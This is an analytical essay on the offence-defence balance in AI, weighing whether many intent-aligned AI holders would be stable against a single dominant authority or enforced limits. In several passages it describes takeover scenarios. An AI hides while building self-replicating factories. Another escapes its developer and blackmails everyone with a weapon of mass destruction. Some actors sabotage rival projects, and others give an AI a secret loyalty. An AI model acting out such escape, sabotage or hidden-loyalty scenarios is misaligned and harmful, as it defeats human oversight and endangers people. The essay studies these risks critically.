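# The offence-defence balance in AI and the case for centralised or restricted development

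## What the offence-defence balance is and why it matters for AI

The offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war, compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Political scientists developed it to explain why rival states sometimes live side by side in reasonable safety and at other times panic, arm themselves and fight. Writers on AI have since used it to ask whether a world with many AI operators would be safe even if every AI did what its operator asked. This question is separate from the most familiar worry about AI, which is that a powerful system will disobey the people who run it.

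Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Intent-aligned AI tries to do what its operator wants, whatever the operator's values are, though it can still misread an order or lack a relevant fact. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. Enough proliferation produces a multipolar world, in which several independent actors have comparable advanced AI.

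The alternative to a multipolar world is one in which a single state, coalition, organisation or AI can stop all others from acting against its decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a tyranny or an elected world government.

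### Why obedient AI leaves conflict in place

Intent alignment ties an AI's aims to those of its operator, but it does not reconcile the aims of different operators. If two governments claim the same island and each has a perfectly obedient AI, the dispute remains, and each side now has a capable system working for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning AI agents with different actors cannot by itself prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. The paper uses "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal but fail to cooperate, and "conflict" for agents whose goals differ. Better communication may fix miscoordination, but conflict can persist even with perfect alignment because each system faithfully pursues its operator's aims.

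*Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on a related distinction by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit between "direct" alignment with a system's user or operator and "social" alignment with the wider range of people it affects. An AI that faithfully helps a burglar is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* goes further, arguing that solving intent alignment first might raise the risk of an existential catastrophe.

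That stronger conclusion does not follow from clashing interests alone. People and states with opposed interests coexist all the time, partly because they would lose too much by attacking one another. The conclusion also needs a premise about how easily one operator could ruin the rest. Seth Herd supplies one in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects that as AGI spreads, some owner will eventually order a system to hide, improve itself and seize power, and that whoever moves first will probably win. One commenter replied that every operator would also have superhuman advice, and that an AI able to foresee a mutual disaster would presumably warn its owner. Good advice could prevent wars that begin in miscalculation, but not a war that one side correctly expects to win. Whether such wars exist depends a good deal on the resources that attack and defence require.

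### The balance as a ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), defined the offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow.

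Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, turned the matter of money into a ratio:

balance = cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory ÷ cost of the forces the defender has deployed

Suppose a defender has spent 100 million dollars on forts and guns, and an attacker would need forces worth 200 million to break through. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 2, so the defence has the advantage. If a new kind of artillery cuts the attacker's cost to 50 million, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the offence has the advantage. A ratio above 1 does not make the defender safe, though, because it doesn't account for how much the attacker can spend. In the first case, an attacker with 300 million would still break through.

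The same figures show why Jervis tied the balance to arms races. Assume that the ratio stays constant as forces grow and that each side's new weapons could be used to attack. At a ratio of 2, fifty cents of defence offsets each dollar of offence. If one state adds 100 million dollars of arms, its neighbour can restore its own safety with 50 million. If the first state sees those arms as a threat, it responds with 25 million, and so on. Total spending approaches 200 million (100 + 50 + 25 + …), and the race dies out. At a ratio of 0.5, the neighbour needs 200 million to offset the first 100 million, the first state needs 400 million to offset that, and spending grows until one of them runs out of money or attacks.

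Timing matters most in a crisis. When striking first gives an advantage, a frightened state has a reason to attack even if it wants nothing its neighbour owns. States that expect to gain from short wars also keep large forces ready, recruit allies in advance and react to ambiguous signs, because the war may be over before the evidence is clear. When defence is the better choice, a state that fears attack prepares to defend itself, and several states can do so at once without alarming each other.

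### The security dilemma and the problem of telling weapons apart

A security dilemma arises when what one side does for its own safety makes others less safe, even if no side is an aggressor. Jervis contrasts this with ordinary life, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut any rival off from its trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

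The severity of the security dilemma depends on how hard it is to attack and on whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones, such as forts. When they can, a peaceful state can reassure its neighbours by buying defensive arms, an aggressor reveals its intentions while it is still arming, and a treaty can ban the weapons that matter for attack. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover the battlefield. Jervis conceded that no simple definition would sort every weapon, but he thought that one could often judge which use predominated.

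One variable can be favourable while the other is not. If attack is far cheaper than defence, peaceful states may find a purely defensive force too expensive and buy offensive arms, even when everyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Much of the reassurance that this distinction provides is then lost. The situation is worst when attack is cheap and the two kinds of weapon look alike.

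AI does poorly on the second variable, whether offence can be distinguished from defence. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the pattern-recognition methods that help a network's owner spot an intruder can also help the intruder avoid detection. They argue that, with some exceptions, advanced systems can be used for either purpose. A rival inspecting a data centre would see much the same chips whether the owner meant to repair software or break into it.

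### What "offence" means

Jervis, Glaser and Kaufmann mostly used "offence" to mean the conquest of territory. Discussions of AI use the word for destruction without conquest and for disabling a rival's AI. Switching between these senses causes much confusion, because a technology can favour the attacker in one sense and the defender in another.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. No state can reliably protect its cities from them, so they overwhelmingly favour offence if "offence" means destruction. Jervis nevertheless called the result a triumph of deterrence, not of the offence, because the attacker will be destroyed in turn. This deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a full attack. In Jervis's view, a state can protect that ability for much less than a rival would spend trying to remove it. Against anyone hoping to seize a nuclear-armed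 country's homeland, nuclear weapons therefore work much like a very strong defence.

Drones are a less settled example. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of releasing AI models for anyone to download, recounts how cheap drones helped Ukraine hold off a larger and better-equipped army. Once both sides had drones, cheap attacks began to force expensive countermeasures, which put defenders at a disadvantage, according to one of the military studies the paper cites. Drones can thus help a country keep its land while making every depot and power station behind the front harder to protect. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, see a similar opportunity for Taiwan, where drones could wear down an invading force and complicate its supply. For this to work, they argue, Taiwan would have to buy cheaply, keep production going under pressure and adapt its military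 doctrine.

Disabling a rival's AI has no close precedent in the older literature. Herd imagines the first holder of AGI breaking into competing projects to sabotage them, then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. Writers on AI safety call this a pivotal act, meaning an action by the first holder of aligned AGI that prevents others from building dangerous AGI. Such an attack need not take land or kill anyone. It is unusual because the victim may lose the tool it would have used to respond. A country whose AI has stopped working may have no reserve comparable to the submarines that can survive the destruction of a country's cities. Nuclear arsenals would still exist, however, and Herd thinks a weak attempt at sabotage could escalate to nuclear war, which should discourage a would-be saboteur.

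Who is attacking also matters. Deterrence works on states because they have cities to lose and their location is known. A small group may stay anonymous, or may not care what happens to it. Between two states, the outcome depends mostly on the ratio of costs and the size of the budgets. With small groups, the absolute price of an attack matters more. Few groups can attempt a devastating attack that costs 50 million dollars, but a great many can if the price drops to 50,000. The defender then has to stop them all, even if defence is still cheap compared with each attack.

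Current concerns about AI are of both kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This is a weak finding, some way short of showing that a novice can develop such weapons with a model's help, but it raises the possibility of an attacker whom the classical theory hardly considered.

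### Why the balance depends on rules as well as technology

Applying the concept to AI means loosening it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations that are slow to update their computer security, describes the balance in terms of the relative investment each side needs for "victory", without mentioning territory. Corsi and colleagues also treat society as a whole as the defender, instead of one of two rival states, and ask whether releasing a given AI system leaves society more exposed or better protected.

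Their main claim is that nobody can tell from the technology alone whether it favours attackers or defenders. A system's raw capability is only one of the six factors they list, along with who has access to it, how easily users can modify it, how its developer releases it, what safeguards and monitoring surround it, and the legal and political setting. OpenAI gave approved developers access to GPT-4 first and then widened access in stages, which left time to watch for misuse and adjust. The developers of another language model, BLOOM, published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could study it and anyone could repurpose it. Two equally capable models released in these two ways would give attackers and defenders different opportunities. The same system can also favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

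Corsi and colleagues think that attackers often start ahead. Exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than guarding against all of them, and making a deepfake takes less than building a system to catch deepfakes everywhere. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on illustrations, and they leave measuring their six factors to future work. Also, if access and safeguards can move the balance, an early lead for attackers is partly a result of policy, and different policy might reverse it.

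There are three competing proposals for that policy. The first is a dominant authority, ideally benevolent, with a large enough lead in AI to stop everyone else from attacking. The second is enforced limits, under which states restrict the building or holding of advanced AI and back the restrictions with inspection and penalties, or with threats. The third is wide access combined with stronger defence, in the hope that many well-protected actors can live with one another's AI without a dominant authority.

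## The argument that a world of many aligned AIs is unstable

Some writers on AI risk think that wide access to advanced AI would end in disaster even if every system obeyed its owner. None of them sets out the whole case in one place, but put together it runs as follows:

1. The people who build AGI will make it follow their own orders.
2. No early holder will use its lead to stop everyone else from building AGI.
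3. AGI that can improve its own design will therefore spread to more and more holders.
4. At least one method of attack open to such AI will beat every available defence, and it will be so cheap or quiet that nobody can enforce a ban on it.
5. With enough holders, someone will sooner or later use that method, and whoever attacks first will probably win.

The conclusion is that a world of many holders ends in extinction or permanent tyranny, unless a dominant authority or enforced limits prevent it.

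### Easy nuclear weapons and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. In the imaginary history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist who discovered this could beg colleagues not to publish, but explaining why would spread the secret. A government could close its physics departments,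 but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess right. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find all of them. Even in the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers ruin many cities, the survivors live without electricity, and the authorities may execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, a set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism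 makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. The motives of people and governments also vary widely. Most pursue their own interests, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

A weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a germ in that time that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A weapon that destroys one city at a time threatens civilisation only if hundreds of people use it. Bostrom thinks hundreds would if it were easy enough, because any large population contains people motivated by hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity.

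Powerful states with ordinary motives could do the same damage if technology made it advantageous to strike first. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Neither superpower would have had a second-strike capability, and fear alone could have pushed either into attacking. He lists AI among the technologies that might create such a situation. In a note, he adds a race to superintelligence, in which the leading developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

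He considers four possible solutions and finds two of them weak. Halting all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, although it makes sense to hold back especially dangerous lines of research. Improving people's motives would do little against weapons that are easy to make. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such weapons for mass destruction, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how few attackers would be enough.

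The two remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Policing would have to catch almost anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. In its most intense form, everyone would wear a necklace of cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor the feeds. Bostrom thinks the cost could fall below 1% of world output. Policing would not stop a state that wants to strike first, so the world would also need an institution able to bind states. That could be a treaty body, or one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. Bostrom would want these capacities in place early, since agreements between states can take decades and the warning before a new weapon appears might last only days.

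Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He leaves the dangers of surveillance and world government largely outside his analysis. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to an earlier version in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), wrote that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups gain the power to do ever more harm, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of such a trend is evidence against the claim that the danger is already growing, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery like easy nuclear weapons, which would leave no trend beforehand.

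### Herd's route from obedient AI to a first strike

Bostrom writes about technology in general. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* applies a similar worry to AGI. Herd thinks the people who will control AGI like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. He also thinks that AI that follows instructions is easier to build than AI that pursues the good of humanity, and that its owners can correct it more easily when something goes wrong. So he expects the first AGIs to follow instructions.

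He then asks whether the owners of the first AGI would stop others from catching up. If AI improves fairly slowly, they will have no miraculous weapon, only sabotage and surveillance, and they may not dare to try. A government is more likely to try, but with a greater risk of nuclear war. If nobody acts, AGI spreads and soon becomes capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version designs a more capable successor.

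Herd compares the resulting situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. In a two-player version with made-up scores, each owner scores 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 4 and the victim 0. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the other does (4 is more than 3, and 1 is more than 0), so both attack and score 1 when they could have had 3. If the game were repeated, the threat of revenge in later rounds could keep both peaceful, but this game has only one round.

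Not every owner has these preferences. Someone who values peace at 4 and conquest at 3 gains from attacking only if the other side is about to attack. Herd fears that "vicious humans" will strike while better ones hope for peace, but he does not assume that most owners want to conquer the world. His scenario requires only one owner who prefers conquest to peace and has a weapon that makes attacking worthwhile, and such an owner is more likely to exist when there are more owners.

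In Herd's scenario, the attacking AI wins by hiding while it builds factories that can copy themselves, underground or away from Earth if necessary. It uses their output to make itself more intelligent and to develop new weapons until it has one that will succeed. Better network security would help little, because the AI would be working outside everyone's networks. Herd lists diverting asteroids and making the sun explode among the possible weapons, but does not explain how anyone would make the sun explode.

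One commenter objected that defenders could grow exponentially too, so the relative strength of the two sides might not change. Herd answered that a ruthless owner would start first, while better people hesitated to turn the Moon into an arms factory. He also thought physics favours destruction, since releasing a lot of energy is easier than withstanding it, but he conceded the outcome was unknown.

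The discussion persuaded Herd that a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could survive for some time, though not indefinitely. He also came to think the danger would be so obvious that the first holders would probably try to stop the spread, even at some risk. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits of their AI to win other governments over. Herd therefore no longer predicts that the second premise will hold, and the argument is now a warning about what would follow if nobody acted.

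### Why the attacker's choice of front matters

Whether a first strike would work depends on the weapons available. A note to Herd's post quotes Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by considering what weapons a successful strike would require. Some way of fighting would have to favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone would have to be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

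A battle between two drone fleets, each directed by an AI, shows what an advantage to the more intelligent side means. If one AI is a much better tactician but the other can even the odds with a few extra drones, resources matter most, whereas if the other needs ten times as many, intelligence matters most and a small force can beat a large one. The condition about cost explains why nuclear weapons have not produced Herd's scenario. They strongly favour attack in the sense of destruction, but they are expensive and hard to build in secret, so it has been possible to limit how many countries have them.

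If the more intelligent side has an advantage, there is less reason to fear a world where many people have AI. The best AI is likely to belong to a few large companies and governments, and if intelligence decides conflicts, they should beat a malcontent with an inferior system. Tyre was mainly considering an AI that had turned against humanity, and he accepts that many aligned systems might hold off the most capable one if its lead were small and the fighting did not favour attack. Someone with an inferior AI threatens everyone only if attack is so easy that the system is good enough anyway, or if its owner can secretly improve it until it is no longer inferior.

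Tyre nevertheless finds all his conditions plausible because of what he calls adverse selection. The attacker can choose any method, so the defender must be ready for all of them. If even one front favours attack, the attacker will strike there, and an average advantage for defence is no protection. Suppose there are ten fronts, each with an independent 10% chance of favouring attack. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. New technology also changes the odds on every front, so a defence that covers them all today may not do so next year.

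Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, state a similar idea as a "single domain theorem": the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in even one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. They consider a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which each layer has holes but the next layer covers them. This works when an attack has to pass through several layers, but fails if a short series of steps gets around them all. For example, an AI could escape from its developer, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, and use the weapon to blackmail everyone else.

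The theorem is close to true by definition, because the hard question lies in the words "enough for a takeover". Otto and SammyDMartin say that it is unclear how strong a capability in one domain would have to be, though they find it plausible that making an extremely deadly bioweapon would qualify. They also estimate the balance in six domains, and call the estimates speculative:

| Domain | Balance now | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
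|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Rapid detection, vaccines and other countermeasures |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Finding and exploiting flaws, self-copying | Proving software correct, automatic repair |
| Information, at scale | Unclear, may favour attack | Mass propaganda | Checking sources, tools against manipulation |
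| Information, one person at a time | Unclear, depends on context | Highly persuasive tailored messages | AI advisers that spot manipulation |
| Physical security | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance, hardened infrastructure, faster response |
| Economic positions | Uncertain | Gathering resources by legal and illegal means | Occupying the same positions first |

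Only biology and computer security clearly favour attack in this table, and the table gives no measurements for either. It also does not show where a victory would be enough to win everything, and the theorem requires that information.

Otto and SammyDMartin argue that the law also handicaps defenders. An attacker's AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and hire people with it. A defender's AI has an owner whom a court can punish, so it must obey the law. A private security company can do little outside its clients' systems. Police can act only after someone has broken the law, and only on their own territory, while an army that acts abroad may start a war. But defenders can openly use money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities, and these advantages could be large. Governments could also give defensive AI more legal freedom, though that would create other dangers.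 The law handicaps companies most and states least, because states' security services already operate in secret. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude only that the overall balance is uncertain.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

If each of many actors has an independent chance of doing something, then, as Bostrom notes, the chance that at least one of them does it approaches certainty as their number grows. Let *p* be each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, *n* the number of holders and *t* the number of years. Then:

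chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

The following figures are an illustration. They use an invented yearly chance of 0.1% per holder and a period of 50 years.

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophic use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain |

For 1,000 holders to be as safe as two, each holder's yearly chance would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 500,000.

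Independence means that no holder's behaviour depends on another's or on a shared cause. If ten holders all responded to the same trigger and so attacked together or not at all, the risk of an attack would be 5%, the same as for one holder. Assuming independence also ignores deterrence, which makes an attack less likely when others can retaliate, and panic, which makes an attack more likely when a rival seems to be preparing one.

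The rate would stay constant only if nobody learned and nothing improved or got worse. If the yearly chance halved every ten years, the risk from ten holders over 50 years would be about 18%, and it would hardly rise after that. But with 1,000 holders, catastrophe would still be almost certain. The rate could also rise as AI becomes more capable or reaches less responsible owners.

The 0.1% counts only successful attacks, so it already accounts for defence. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, holders could make 100 times as many attempts for the same risk. The calculation therefore shows how low the rate of successful attacks must be if there are many holders, but it cannot show that attack has the advantage.

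Nuclear history does not show what a realistic rate would be. When Bostrom wrote, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 73 years. Even if nine states had been armed throughout that time, each with a 0.1% chance per year of using one, the odds that none would do so would have been slightly better than even. The record therefore fits that rate about as well as it fits a much lower one.

### Whether an early holder could prevent the attack

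A commenter on Herd's post thought that two of its steps contradict each other. Herd argues that the first holder of AGI would struggle to stop others from building their own, and that a later holder who attacked first would probably win. But a winner who could not stop others from building AGI would soon face a new rival, so a winning attack would have to be a pivotal act, meaning one that prevents further AGI. If a late attacker can manage this, it is unclear why an early holder could not.

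Herd agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but argued that an act can be feasible and still be difficult and bloody. Decent owners may therefore put it off until it has become even bloodier. A selfish owner will find it much easier to order an AI to hide and build a robot army. Herd fears that the worst person to have AGI will be the first to use it this way.

This reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the argument depend on people's characters and on timing. The argument now works only if cautious owners hold an early lead and do nothing with it until a ruthless owner has AGI good enough to overtake them. Herd gives a plausible reason why ruthless people would act sooner once they had comparable systems, but no evidence that they would get those systems in time. Another commenter pointed out that preventing others from taking over the world may be much easier than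 taking it over. If so, an early owner of AGI could block a takeover without being able to carry one out.

### Whether one weak front loses the war

Tyre reports an objection from a reader who doubted that choosing where to fight helps attackers so much. By that reasoning, Russia should have been able to demolish Ukraine because it could choose any method of attack, but it could not. Even a strong advantage in one area may not decide a war. In the First World War, German submarines severely restricted Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but Germany still lost.

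Tyre was unsure how to respond. He raised the possibility that most aggressors want to take something from their victims, so they do not use every means of destroying them. Russia has nuclear weapons and could have annihilated Ukraine if that had been its aim. He also suggested that very one-sided conflicts may end quickly or never begin, which would leave history books full of wars in which neither side had a great advantage.

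His point about aims suggests a limit to the adverse-selection argument. An attacker who only wants to destroy may need just one open front, for example to release a pathogen that kills billions. An attacker who wants to rule afterwards must also survive retaliation, hold on to power and prevent new rivals from appearing, and could fail at any of these. The argument is therefore more convincing about destruction than about the takeover that Herd describes.

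Another commenter asked what keeps the present world safe, given that nuclear and biological weapons already favour attack. Herd answered that AGI might allow an attacker to win without being destroyed in return, and that it might spread much more widely than those weapons have. Both differences would matter if they are real, but the first is what the rest of the argument is supposed to establish.

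### Whether the holders could cooperate

The commenter who pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice said the advice would help only if treating the situation as winner-takes-all clearly led to disaster and there was a cooperative alternative that was better for the typical participant. Herd was not sure that such an alternative exists, but he agreed with another suggestion, that a fair division of fast-growing wealth would reduce the temptation to strike first. He thought this might keep the peace among a few holders, who could then act together to stop AGI from spreading further. He did not expect it to restrain "teenagers and other malcontents".

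A commenter later challenged the comparison with a game played only once. They argued that real conflicts rarely end after one move, and that an aggressor faces a natural coalition of everyone who wants to survive, which grows as players are added. Herd granted that nuclear deterrence might become stronger with more nuclear powers, because more of them might retaliate.

A new holder could attack, but could also punish an attack by someone else. Adding holders therefore might not always increase the danger, contrary to the cumulative risk argument. Small hidden groups are hard to deter, though, so adding holders of that kind increases the danger with little to offset it.

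### Which premises have support

The claim that AGI will obey its owners is one of the better-supported parts of the argument. Herd gives reasons for it, and another commenter on his post added that anyone with an openly available model can easily remove the values its developer gave it, leaving it obedient and almost as capable. Some evidence also supports the claim that a few people would use weapons of mass destruction if they could. Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

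Herd mostly assumes that AGI will spread if nobody intervenes, and does not estimate how far or how fast. When a commenter suggested that states could delay it for decades by controlling the manufacture of advanced chips, Herd replied that better algorithms would probably make existing chips sufficient. Neither had figures that could settle the matter.

The least supported claims are that some attack will beat every defence and that the first attacker will probably win. Adverse selection gives a real reason to expect that defence will be weak on some front, but it does not show that defeat there would decide the whole conflict, or that ordinary holders would have the means to attack there. Herd's case that a first strike would succeed relies on secret factories and robots that did not exist when he wrote.

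Even if all five premises are true, a dominant authority or enforced limits may be needed only temporarily. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent the damage. He doubts this is possible for nuclear explosions. Closing the vulnerability to an engineered disease might take detection and vaccines fast enough to stop an outbreak before it spreads.

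## The case for a single dominant authority, and its dangers

If attacking takes few resources and many people have the means, one remedy is to let only a single dominant authority keep that ability. The authority would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AGI and then refrain from abusing its own, but it would not have to defend against every possible attack.

### What a dominant authority could solve

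Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that independent states may never solve. Rivals can all dislike paying for an arms race but continue it because none dares to stop first. A higher authority could forbid it. In another of Bostrom's examples, one state or clique gets superintelligence first and takes most of the world's wealth. An authority that already existed might have shared the gains more evenly.

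Such an authority does not have to control everything. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and that people hardly notice. He also imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, so the code could spread everywhere without a ruler. Writers on AI mostly discuss a cruder route, in which one project gets far ahead and its owners become the authority.

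The argument for establishing such an authority early is that dangerous AI takes less hardware to build as algorithms improve. While only a few huge data centres can produce it, an authority can monitor them without intruding on many people. If small firms, and then people at home, could later do the same work, the authority would have to monitor them too. Waiting could therefore make the eventual policing much more oppressive.

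Even selfish rulers might provide for everyone if AI made the world rich enough. If AI multiplied world output by 100, a ruling group that gave away 1% of it would hand out as much as the whole world produces now. Most people want to help others to some degree, so a few members of the group might pay for everyone to live well. The public could still use AI to develop medicines, for instance, once the authority had removed the AI's ability to design weapons.

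### How one project could get far enough ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, popularised the idea of a pivotal act. In a version of the argument that Critch (2022) had heard from dozens of people and sets out in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. The first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force. It might threaten them, hack into their computers, or send tiny robots to destroy their hardware. Herd worries about AI that obeys a vicious owner rather than AI that disobeys, but shutting down every other project would deal with both.

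Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to take the lead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) often cites him when describing what it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI can improve itself, a small lead grows until nobody can close it.

If AI speeds up research, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a rival is always six months behind. If capability, on some scale, doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable (2⁶), which may be enough to decide a war.

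A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide one even against a nuclear power. Robot factories, for example, might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Once it was clear that America would win, he would have it offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has similarly hoped that democracies could turn superior AI into a lasting advantage. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who hold this view rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win, and instead present the race as something America must attempt.

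The first project to build AGI might also become a world government without planning to. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, observes that someone must decide whose orders the first AGI follows, and that the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, that board will control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage competing projects. It could give the power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it wanted to. Forethought calls the scenario speculative, and it depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how far the project can manage without outside suppliers.

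### Four forms of authority

To remove the instability, an authority would have to find every serious AGI project, stop it and survive the response. It would also have to guard its own models against theft, and keep all this up until people could afford a defence against the worst attacks. How hard that is depends on who is in charge.

| Form | What it would have to be able to do | Where it could fail |
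|---|---|---|
| One company | Stop the projects of foreign states while keeping control of its own | Its government can watch it and take it over |
| One state | Stop nuclear-armed rivals without a ruinous war | Rivals threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips |
| Coalition of states | Stop outsiders and keep its members in agreement | Excluded states steal its models or attack it |
| Shared international project | Bring rivals' work under joint control and detect secret projects | Leading states refuse to give up power, or members cheat |

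Forethought considers a company less likely to rule the world than a state or a coalition, because the company's own government starts with far more force. If a company did manage it, its AGI would probably answer to the chief executive or the largest shareholders, and corporate boards aren't designed to govern a population. A single state would face fewer constraints, but other countries could threaten it until it gave them access to its AGI. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten, which would protect its members but make it more dangerous to everyone else. Its members could also oppose one another if one turned authoritarian.

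Forethought leans towards a coalition of democracies under a temporary arrangement, which the members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes were allocated by population, a country could gain power by adding citizens, perhaps digital ones. Giving each country one vote would leave about 100 small countries each with at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become badly disproportionate over time.

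Forethought gives several reasons for not including every country in the coalition. The United States would probably refuse such an arrangement, and in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, the figure was 31%. Forethought also compares the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to 100 million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and going on to eight billion adds only one or two more. This may be a fair rough measure of how many moral outlooks are represented, but it does not measure what the coalition might do to the billions left out.

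Those billions might also resist. Forethought expects excluded countries to be more willing to steal models, skip safety work or bomb data centres, so it wants them to receive large benefits and credible assurances that they will keep their sovereignty. The assurances are harder to provide than the benefits, because outsiders would know that a coalition able to disarm anyone could break its promises.

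### Whether the rulers would stay benevolent

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Intent-aligned AI could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials without ever refusing. A small group with sole control of such AI might therefore seize a state that no such group could seize today.

A second Forethought note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), argues that a single project would make such a coup easier. Without competitors, the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so its leaders could keep them. They could also give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve an institution but actually served one person, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that a system able to defeat foreign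 armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, regardless of constitutional limits.

A single dominant authority could become dangerous even if its first ruler is good, because rulers change their minds and eventually have successors. The risk accumulates over successive rulers, as it does across many actors who hold powerful AI at the same time. Suppose each new leader has a 5% chance of becoming a tyrant whom nobody can remove. After 20 leaders, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

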